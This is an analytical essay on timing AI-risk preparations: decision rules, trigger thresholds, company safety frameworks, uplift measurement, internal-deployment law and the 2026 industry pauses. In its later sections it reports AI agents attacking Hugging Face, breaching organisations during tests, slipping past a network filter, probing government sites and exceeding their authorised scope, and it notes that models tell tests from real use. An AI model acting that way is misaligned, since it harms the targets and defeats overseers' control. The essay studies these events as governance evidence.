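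Measures to steer and constrain an explosion vary much more in cost and in how easily they can be reversed. Governments could work with data centre operators on procedures for pausing particular research jobs, which would cost little until someone used them. They could also steer AI towards neglected diseases through advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a treatment if someone develops it and pays almost nothing if nobody does. Caps on capabilities are far harder to undo if they turn out to be a mistake.

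The term W in the decision rule accounts for this difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coming year's evidence will show that a government rule is badly designed. If replacing the rule would cost 1, waiting for that evidence saves 0.2 on average. If companies and agencies have organised themselves around the rule and replacing it would cost 30, waiting saves 6 on average. That is more than the average benefit of 5 from a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 100, so that chance no longer justifies starting. A clause that makes the rule lapse unless legislators renew it would lower the cost of a mistake.

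For measures that help society adapt, the strongest reason to start early is that AI won't speed up everything equally. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, where most of the work is digital, defenders may be able to keep up. Medical defences will probably still take a long time to prepare even as AI improves, so it makes sense to start on them before software defences that AI may soon be able to write.

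### Problems that later AI systems could solve

Some preparation may be wasted because later AI systems will do it better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a sceptical argument that alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend, is the only thing worth working on now. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems.

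They accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra money for finding drug candidates by hand will help only until it does. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences to come late in the process, so for now they mainly want a few people to develop expertise in each. In the decision rule, D is close to zero for such work because AI would prevent most of the same loss without it.

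Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use that system to restore the balance of power. AI could also become good at mass persuasion before it becomes good at helping governments respond.

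Other problems come later but have to be tackled early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years. Political terms usually last years, so voters may choose the people who will govern during an intelligence explosion long before it begins. Governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty even if superintelligence could draft it in seconds.

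An agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold it. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling all the resources that superintelligence makes available, and someone offers it a guaranteed 20% share instead. If it values resources by their square root, so that each additional unit matters less, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it should accept. Once it has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 and keeping a 20% share is worth 0.45, so it has no selfish reason to share.

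A winner might break the agreement, which weakens this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible. An agreement would be worth more if it gave each side some control over the other's chips or data centres before anyone won, but such an agreement is much harder to negotiate than a promise.

Their examples still show that some preparations other than alignment can't wait. The sceptic is right that a takeover by misaligned AI would make these preparations useless, but the chance of one only reduces their expected value. If that chance is 30%, D falls from 100 to 70 and the break-even probability rises from 2% to 2.9%, which would change few decisions.

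Governments can also do inexpensive work to make later AI help usable. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. If procurement rules still keep officials from using the best AI advice when a crisis comes, its quality won't matter much. Changing those rules and training staff would take a few years at most, and governments would benefit even if AI stopped improving.

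### Which work to do first

Even when a problem needs early attention, some work on it is better left until later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord described one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spent ten years on one approach to AI safety might find that the approach was wrong, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

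Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Time spent recruiting or raising money can produce much more labour later. Ord thought it plausible that an early hour of movement-building could yield a hundred extra hours of work. He therefore recommended focusing on these activities for about a decade and leaving more of the specific research to later decades.

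Ord's advice depended on having decades before advanced AI arrived. In the survey he used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. A movement that grew by 20% a year would be only 1.7 times as large after three years but 237 times as large after 30, although Ord expected growth to level off before long. If AI is only a few years away, most of the return from growth disappears, and people who already have the skills should do more of the direct work themselves.

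Ord was least sure about what he called serial depth, the number of steps that people have to complete in order. Some research has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Examples from business suggested to him that such work might need to start a couple of years ahead at most. That hardly mattered when the forecast was 30 years, but it takes up most of a three-year forecast. Work with many consecutive steps, such as designing a verification method, testing it and getting rival governments to trust it, should now start much earlier relative to other work than it would have in 2014.

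Nearsightedness also remains a problem. Researchers can now study AI systems that do real research, which makes the threat easier to see, but they still don't know whether a superintelligent system would resemble today's language models. Ord pointed out that money, political influence and committed people tend to stay useful, because their use can change as people learn more. A safety institute with good engineers who can change projects is therefore a better early investment than an equally expensive programme tied to one model design.

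### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments face a broader version of the same trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

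Rules based on computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments apply extra requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This was a sensible measure when the rules were written, but it has become less informative because developers have since improved their models by letting them compute for longer while they answer. Bengio and colleagues observe that this could make the thresholds less effective, since a model trained below the threshold may gain new abilities in use.

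They argue that waiting also has a downside, since major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Waiting helps only if it produces evidence. They report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A government that postpones a decision without collecting better data might therefore know little more a year later.

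David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, long before modern AI. He argued that people can control a technology most easily while it is young, before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and costly. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes.

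*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology is hard to control late because people and institutions adjust to it, and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. In AI, for example, a laboratory that hands its coding to AI agents may lose the staff and habits it would need to work without them, and investors who have paid for data centres will resist any rule that leaves the chips idle.

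Collingridge's argument implies that waiting can lengthen the lead time as well as postpone the start. Suppose superintelligence has a 1.5% chance of arriving in the fourth year and the same chance in the fifth. If a year's delay only moves the completion of a three-year measure from year three to year four, the expected loss is 1.5, which is less than 2, so waiting is better. If growing opposition also adds a year to the work, the measure isn't ready until year five. The expected loss then covers both years and rises to 3, so the planner should start now.

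*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) observed that researchers widely cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage closely with the rest of his work. That less-studied work includes his advice to keep several options open, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes, and prefer decisions that people can correct. A government following this advice might attach a review date to a rule about computing power and let regulators add other measures of capability. It would still be acting on incomplete evidence, but a mistake would do less damage.

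This is a better response to the evidence dilemma than looking for a perfect moment to act. But some decisions can't be both effective and easy to correct. An international pause, for example, would work only if countries believed the others would keep to it, and they would have little reason to believe that if any country could abandon the pause at short notice.

### The costs of moving early

Slowing AI delays its benefits. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other advances by years or decades. If society loses 10 for every year that development is limited, introducing the limits a year early raises W from 2 to 12 and the break-even probability from 2% to 12%. A planner who supports several early measures at a 5% chance of arrival can therefore oppose these limits without being inconsistent.

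Governments may also misuse emergency powers, for instance by stopping the data centre jobs of a company that had criticised them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that putting all advanced AI development into a single project could leave a few people with far too much power, even though it might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Courts and legislatures can limit such powers most easily at the start, which is another reason to prepare emergency measures before anyone needs them.

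A false alarm can make later warnings less credible. Suppose officials announce that superintelligence is about to arrive, and it doesn't. If this lowers the chance that people will act on a later, correct warning from 80% to 60%, and there is a 30% chance that such a warning will be needed, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. That is more than the expected loss of 5 that justified starting the three-year measure. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the harm from a careless announcement could exceed the benefit of starting early.

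A false alarm damages planners' credibility mainly because they predicted superintelligence, so they can avoid most of the damage by preparing without predicting it. A government that says it is preparing for a 5% chance of superintelligence hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't arrive, just as a homeowner hasn't wasted money on insurance if the house doesn't burn down. But newspapers may leave out the percentage, and the public may remember only that the government expected superintelligence. Burdensome measures attract the most publicity, so this is another reason to require stronger evidence for them.

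The US administration argues that not being first is the larger risk. In the decision rule, this risk raises W for any measure that slows American companies. W rises by the increase in the chance that a rival gets ahead, multiplied by the loss if it does. If a limit raised that chance by ten percentage points and the loss were 60, W would rise by 6. A 5% chance of preventing a loss of 100 would then no longer be enough to justify the limit, because the expected benefit is only 5.

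The argument has some force against one country preparing alone. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may face a trade-off between safety measures and its own AI development, particularly when it thinks other countries aren't adopting comparable measures. But the argument doesn't apply to measures that barely slow development, such as reporting, emergency plans and medical countermeasures. A government that wants to win a race also needs to know how fast its own companies are moving.

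It also assumes that the winner could control the system it built. If no country could control a superintelligent system, losing to a rival would be little worse than winning, and the addition to W would shrink. Chan and colleagues also warn that a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage might threaten or attack that rival first. Racing could increase that risk even if the leading country never intended to use its advantage.

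A country with a large lead could use some of it to slow down during the most dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries might even agree to let it keep its lead, if it could credibly promise to share power and benefits afterwards. The country could then be careful and still be first, but only if it were willing to give up part of its lead, and a government that sees any slowdown as a threat probably wouldn't be. Verification is the most useful early measure for such a government, because slowing down would be much less risky if it could check that its rivals were slowing down too.

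### Preparing for more than one future

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts, so a plan that works only if one forecast is right looks risky, however careful the forecasters are. Suppose a detailed plan for an automated researcher arriving in 2028 would prevent a loss of 100, but only if events followed the expected course, which has a 10% chance. The plan's expected value is 10. A stronger emergency agency might prevent a loss of only 30, but if it had a 60% chance of being useful, its expected value would be 18.

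MacAskill and Moorhouse favour measures that improve decisions in many areas, along with more specific ones that would help in many possible futures. They compare today's planners with people in 1925, who couldn't have predicted most of the problems the next century of technology would bring but could still have built institutions good at noticing and handling surprises. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments today pay technical experts more and drop hiring rules that reject skilled people who lack formal qualifications.

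Relying less on any single AI system would also help in many possible futures. According to Bengio and colleagues, applications in healthcare, finance and education depend on a small number of models, so one fault can spread to all of them. Collingridge preferred systems made of many small units to those made of a few large ones for much the same reason. A hospital that can switch to another model or continue without AI would be better prepared for a dangerous AI system, a cyberattack or an ordinary outage.

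The case for resilience can be taken too far. A hospital's backup plan won't reveal a secret training run, and a well-staffed government still can't verify a pause without the right tools. Almost anyone can also describe the spending they already wanted as resilience. A fair test is to ask a proposal's supporters whether they would still fund it if superintelligence became much less likely, and how it would help them if superintelligence arrived.

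Medical countermeasures do well on both questions. Verification tools would be much less useful if superintelligence became unlikely, so the case for them depends more on the forecast. But they would take years to develop and little would be lost if they went unused, so a few percent chance of needing them in the year that matters could justify starting.

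## Thresholds that tell planners when to act

A small chance of superintelligence can justify starting work on medical countermeasures, but not capping AI capabilities. For the more burdensome measures, planners can do the groundwork now and agree in advance what evidence would be enough to start them. They can do this by setting a trigger threshold, which is a measured level at which a stated action is to begin.

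### What a trigger needs

A trigger needs a measurable indicator, such as how much AI speeds up research overall. It also needs a threshold, say a doubling of the pace, and an action that follows when the indicator reaches it, such as halting larger training runs until inspectors approve the safeguards. Someone who wouldn't lose money if the threshold were reached needs to check the measurement.

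Many proposed thresholds lack a necessary part, such as an indicator to measure or an action to take. "Slow down if AI becomes dangerous" includes no indicator of danger. A company that only publishes its research uplift every quarter hasn't committed to doing anything if the figure rises. A company that sets the threshold, takes the measurement and judges the result will also be tempted to treat ambiguous evidence as showing that the threshold hasn't been reached.

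Indicators also differ in how much warning they give. A test of what AI could do gives more warning than a measurement of research speed, but a model can pass one without speeding up anyone's research. A measured acceleration is harder to dispute, but it is only available once research has already sped up.

### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that does AI research. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic described its two tests when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The first is whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and the second is whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress.

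| Threshold | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | tighter security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | tighter security and a written safety case |
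| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | the same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic | AI could substitute for research staff, or has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period | public risk reports and safety plans, with no promise to pause if a competitor is close |

Only OpenAI has a research threshold that triggers a halt, and that threshold is very high. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold would probably be reached first, but the word "substantially" lets the company decide when that has happened. Anthropic's twofold figure is the easiest for outsiders to check, but the company has to do little when it reaches it. OpenAI's wording may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

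### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and decided that the model did not cross the company's research threshold. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers, and internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

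That phrase requires progress to be twice as fast, the increase to last, and AI to be the cause. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring or buying chips, it would not meet the test. A short-lived jump from one unusually good model would not meet it either.

Anthropic wrote that outside testing agreed with its decision. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

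The decision looked less secure within weeks. Mowshowitz notes that the September card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae reports that the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, which METR's November assessment raised to 1.9 by including unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October, so the September card could not have covered all of them.

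If METR's guess at AI's share of the increase is right, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is below 2. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company already appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The choice of baseline could explain the disagreement, since Claude was already helping with research during METR's earlier comparison period. If that help made research 1.2 times as fast, AI's full effect would be 1.2 × 1.7, or just over 2. So whether AI has doubled the pace may depend on a modest gain in 2024 and 2025 that nobody measured well. METR's estimate of the present pace is even more uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times the baseline pace.

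Anthropic's September decision was defensible given the figures it had. By November, the evidence no longer supported a confident answer on whether the threshold had been crossed, and a careful company would assume it had. According to Sam McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat, the analysis he promised will cover where Anthropic stands against its policy and include new safety and security measures.

### How much notice a threshold gives

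A threshold is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. In the AI Futures Project's uplift model, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles every five months. If d is the doubling time, the time it takes uplift to rise from U₁ to U₂ is

notice = d × log₂((U₂ − 1) / (U₁ − 1))

Going from 2 times to 10 times the normal pace, at which point a decade of progress would take a year, requires 5 × log₂(9/1), or about 16 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is for software engineers' uplift, and the pace of research as a whole may grow more slowly, which would give planners more notice.

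A planner can also work backwards. If a plan needs L months, it has to start when uplift reaches

1 + (U₂ − 1) / 2^(L/d)

For a plan that needs 24 months and must be ready by the time uplift reaches 10, this gives 1 + 9/27.9, or about 1.3.

| Time the plan needs | Start at this uplift if the excess doubles every 3 months | every 5 months | every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3× | 4.9× | 6.4× |
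| 12 months | 1.6× | 2.7× | 4.2× |
| 24 months | 1.04× | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 36 months | 1.002× | 1.06× | 1.4× |

An uplift of 1.3 is hard to distinguish from measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of roughly 16%. With errors of that size, a laboratory with no speed-up would measure 1.3 or more about one time in 20, and a laboratory with a true uplift of 1.3 would measure less than that half the time. Lowering the trigger to 1.14 would catch 80% of laboratories whose true uplift is 1.3, but about a fifth of laboratories with no speed-up would also set it off. These figures don't account for the harder problem of deciding how much of a speed-up AI caused.

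Checking also takes time. METR needed about twelve weeks to study Anthropic and publish its findings. If "sustained" means six months and an outside check takes another three, a laboratory that reaches an uplift of 2 times today gets confirmation in nine months. By then its uplift is already about 4.5 times, and less than seven of the 16 months remain.

OpenAI's Critical level would give far less notice. It is reached when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it used to, which means progress is about 5 times as fast. If the company waited four months to confirm this, progress would by then be about 8 times as fast, and it would reach 10 times in less than two more months.

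Thresholds based on uplift suit measures that take a year or less, such as inspections, emergency powers or a prepared cap on training. Planners have to start slower measures based on a forecast. Anthropic seems to have passed the 1.3 level already, since AI's contribution there is about 1.7 according to METR's central figures. Under Kokotajlo's doubling time, that would leave 18 months before a tenfold uplift, which is too short for a 24-month plan that begins now.

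### Fourteen metrics

To get an earlier warning, planners would have to track something other than the pace of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics that companies and outside organisations could track. Several serve more than one purpose, so the table lists each under its main use.

| What it tracks | Metrics | When it would move |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | scores on research tests; trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | before companies hand over the work |
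| How much AI does in practice | staff surveys; AI's role in major decisions; researchers' time; staff numbers and performance; use of computing power; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | as companies hand over the work |
| How fast AI improves | computing power needed to reach a fixed score | after the research pays off |
| Whether people keep control | tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research | varies, and often after something goes wrong |

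Chan and colleagues call the test scores a leading indicator. The comparison trials can show when people stop contributing. Researchers still add value as long as teams of researchers and AI outperform AI working alone. If AI alone did better, a company would have much less reason to keep people involved. Neither metric shows how far away full automation is, because the tests leave out most of what makes research difficult, including vague goals and coordination between projects.

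Permission lists would probably change next. They record which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval, such as launching a training run, and a company normally has to grant a permission before its systems can use it. The lists are also easy to collect, and changes in them are hard to confuse with changes in hiring or prices.

The financial and staffing figures come later. If a laboratory's spending shifts from 60% on computing power and 40% on researchers to 85% and 15%, AI may have replaced human labour, or chips may just have become a larger expense. Staff numbers could even rise until shortly before full automation, because good tools make each researcher more valuable, so a planner who waited for layoffs could act too late.

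The oversight metrics detect a different danger. For one, testers instruct an AI system in a copy of the company's research environment to sabotage experiments or hide a flaw in the code, then count how often the company's controls catch it. For another, reviewers recheck a random sample of AI-made code and analyses and record which defects human review missed. Chan and colleagues recommend reading such figures together. It would be a serious concern if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, even if neither change looked alarming alone.

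They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research. Suppose AI makes the teams that build more capable models three times as productive, but the safety teams only 1.5 times. Safeguards would then fall further behind each year, even if the overall speed-up were moderate, and a single figure for uplift would not show the gap.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments receive confidential reports on AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and computing's share of spending. None of these is among the earliest indicators, so officials who want time to act should also ask for the permission lists and the comparison trials.

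### What the law requires inside laboratories

A law that requires reporting only from a model's release doesn't cover the months when a company uses its strongest model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European rules treated this internal use as of January 2026.

Under nearly identical rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review those assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company, and they must send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

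The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that it would cover most models used inside a laboratory. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers assess serious risks throughout a model's life and update their assessment when the model's capabilities change materially.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
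|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information on internal use | confidential summary each quarter | confidential summary each quarter | general description of safety processes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | reporting throughout the model's life |
| Developers must register | no | yes, every two years | not addressed |
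| Protection for whistleblowers | yes, for staff who handle safety risks | no | yes, for staff who report serious risks to the authorities |

The rules have large gaps. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when experimental use becomes regulated use. Companies also judge which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single adjustment seemed worth disclosing.

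The quarterly reports summarize test results without including them, and neither state gives regulators a way to verify the summaries. In Europe, companies don't have to submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities until they place it on the market. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign of a system used only inside a company. New York's register identifies developers but not the models they run, so it solves only part of this problem.

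None of these rules contains a trigger for research automation. A regulator could learn from a summary that AI had tripled the pace of research and have no prescribed response. Quarterly reporting is also slow compared with the change it would have to detect. With a five-month doubling time, an uplift of 2 at the start of a quarter becomes 2.5 by the end. The easiest improvement would be to add three or four of Chan and colleagues' metrics to the summaries companies already have to write.

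### Saturated tests, self-reporting and rewritten promises

A test can confirm that a model is below a threshold only if a model above it would score differently. Once models pass everything, the test no longer separates the two. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work are "fully saturated" and that the company is "going on vibes". This is harsh, because Anthropic also has trend data and staff surveys, but the decision does depend more on the judgement of the company's employees when tests stop being informative.

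Outsiders cannot easily rely on Anthropic's judgement. METR regarded the informal polls in which Anthropic staff claimed a 12-fold gain as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had read an unpublished supplement as well as the public report. It was criticising the report's argument, so the risk may still have been low.

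Outside review therefore worked in both cases, exposing weak support for one claim and producing a better estimate for another. However, METR took part by invitation, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. A company that disliked the result could invite no reviewers next time.

Companies can also change their commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies mainly on published plans for safeguards and regular risk reports.

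The new condition makes the commitment weakest when AI is advancing fastest, because that is when competitors are most likely to be close behind. It is also when a pause would be most valuable. There is still a reasonable case for the change. If a careful company pauses alone while a careless one continues, the world may become less safe, and an honest conditional promise is better than one the company expects to break.

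Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that the company had updated its threshold for automating AI research since the previous report. A company can have a good reason to revise a threshold, since an early one may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It could make revisions easier to trust by announcing them several months ahead, explaining whether a current model would have crossed the old threshold, and applying the new one only to models it has not yet trained.

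### What prompted the pauses of 2026

The year 2026 offers an unusually good test of what makes AI companies slow down, because several of them did.

| Date | Decision | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training and delays its largest planned run | an incident, and a possible cyber threshold |
| August | Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests and some riskier training | incidents |
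| 1 September | OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities | a cyber threshold |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | incidents, and faster AI research |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | incidents |
| 28 September | the press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | poor results in safety tests |

On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest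 planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The attack and the threshold warning came so close together that nobody outside the company can say which mattered more in the decision to pause training.

Anthropic's pause had a clearer cause. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cyber tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also raised its formal rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low in July to low by 1 September, citing the recent disclosures as the reason for its greater uncertainty.

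The restriction on Astra is the best example of a threshold working as intended. OpenAI had defined the Critical cyber level beforehand, declared that the model had reached it, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Cyber capability is easier to handle this way than research automation, because a model either can or can't break into a well-defended system, and a company can restrict who uses that ability. Limiting customers' access doesn't prevent faster AI research if the company's own staff keep using the model.

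Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Amodei wants progress slow enough for safety practices to stay ahead of capabilities, but fast enough to remain competitive with China and deliver benefits in medicine.

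The Indian Express presents the essay as a response to the summer's hacking incidents. Amodei also wrote that AI had begun contributing to its own improvement across the industry, so the research trend partly prompted the essay too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his proposal, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

Ten days later Anthropic released a new leading model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's first release since the call for pacing and says that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested it beforehand. The release doesn't contradict the essay, since pacing doesn't mean stopping. But a general aim of pacing isn't enough to judge whether Opus 5.5 came too soon. That would require a number for how far ahead safety practices should be and a way to measure it.

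OpenAI's broadest pause came on or shortly before 25 September and covered training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both outlets linked the pause to incidents, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported from the Wall Street Journal.

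Neither a research-automation threshold nor a forecast of superintelligence set off any of these pauses. Most of them followed incidents, and companies reacted to the attacks within weeks. That is understandable, because an attack on a named company is much harder to dispute than an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval. But incidents only reveal bad behaviour. A laboratory whose agents followed every instruction could reach a tenfold research pace without one, so research speed needs its own trigger. The response to METR's November findings will show whether a measurement can prompt a company to slow down before anything goes wrong.

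### The US Super Intelligence Force

The United States government began its own review on 4 October 2026, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the group has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the role of the federal government. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations among those the group will consult.

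The task force's charter is more specific about incidents. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing risks. The task force can continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to a government agency.

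The task force seems unlikely to lead to new obligations for companies soon. Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and backs a voluntary framework of outside audits and stronger internal controls, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the task force, has called on the industry to police itself. Clayton's stated concern is the risk of not being first.

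Planners who disagree with all of that could still find the review useful, because the officials reviewing incident reports could also ask laboratories how much AI speeds up their research and what their AI systems are permitted to do. If the officials' recommendations cover only hacks and breaches, the federal government will hear about the next escaped agent but could miss a laboratory that has tripled its pace of research without announcing it.
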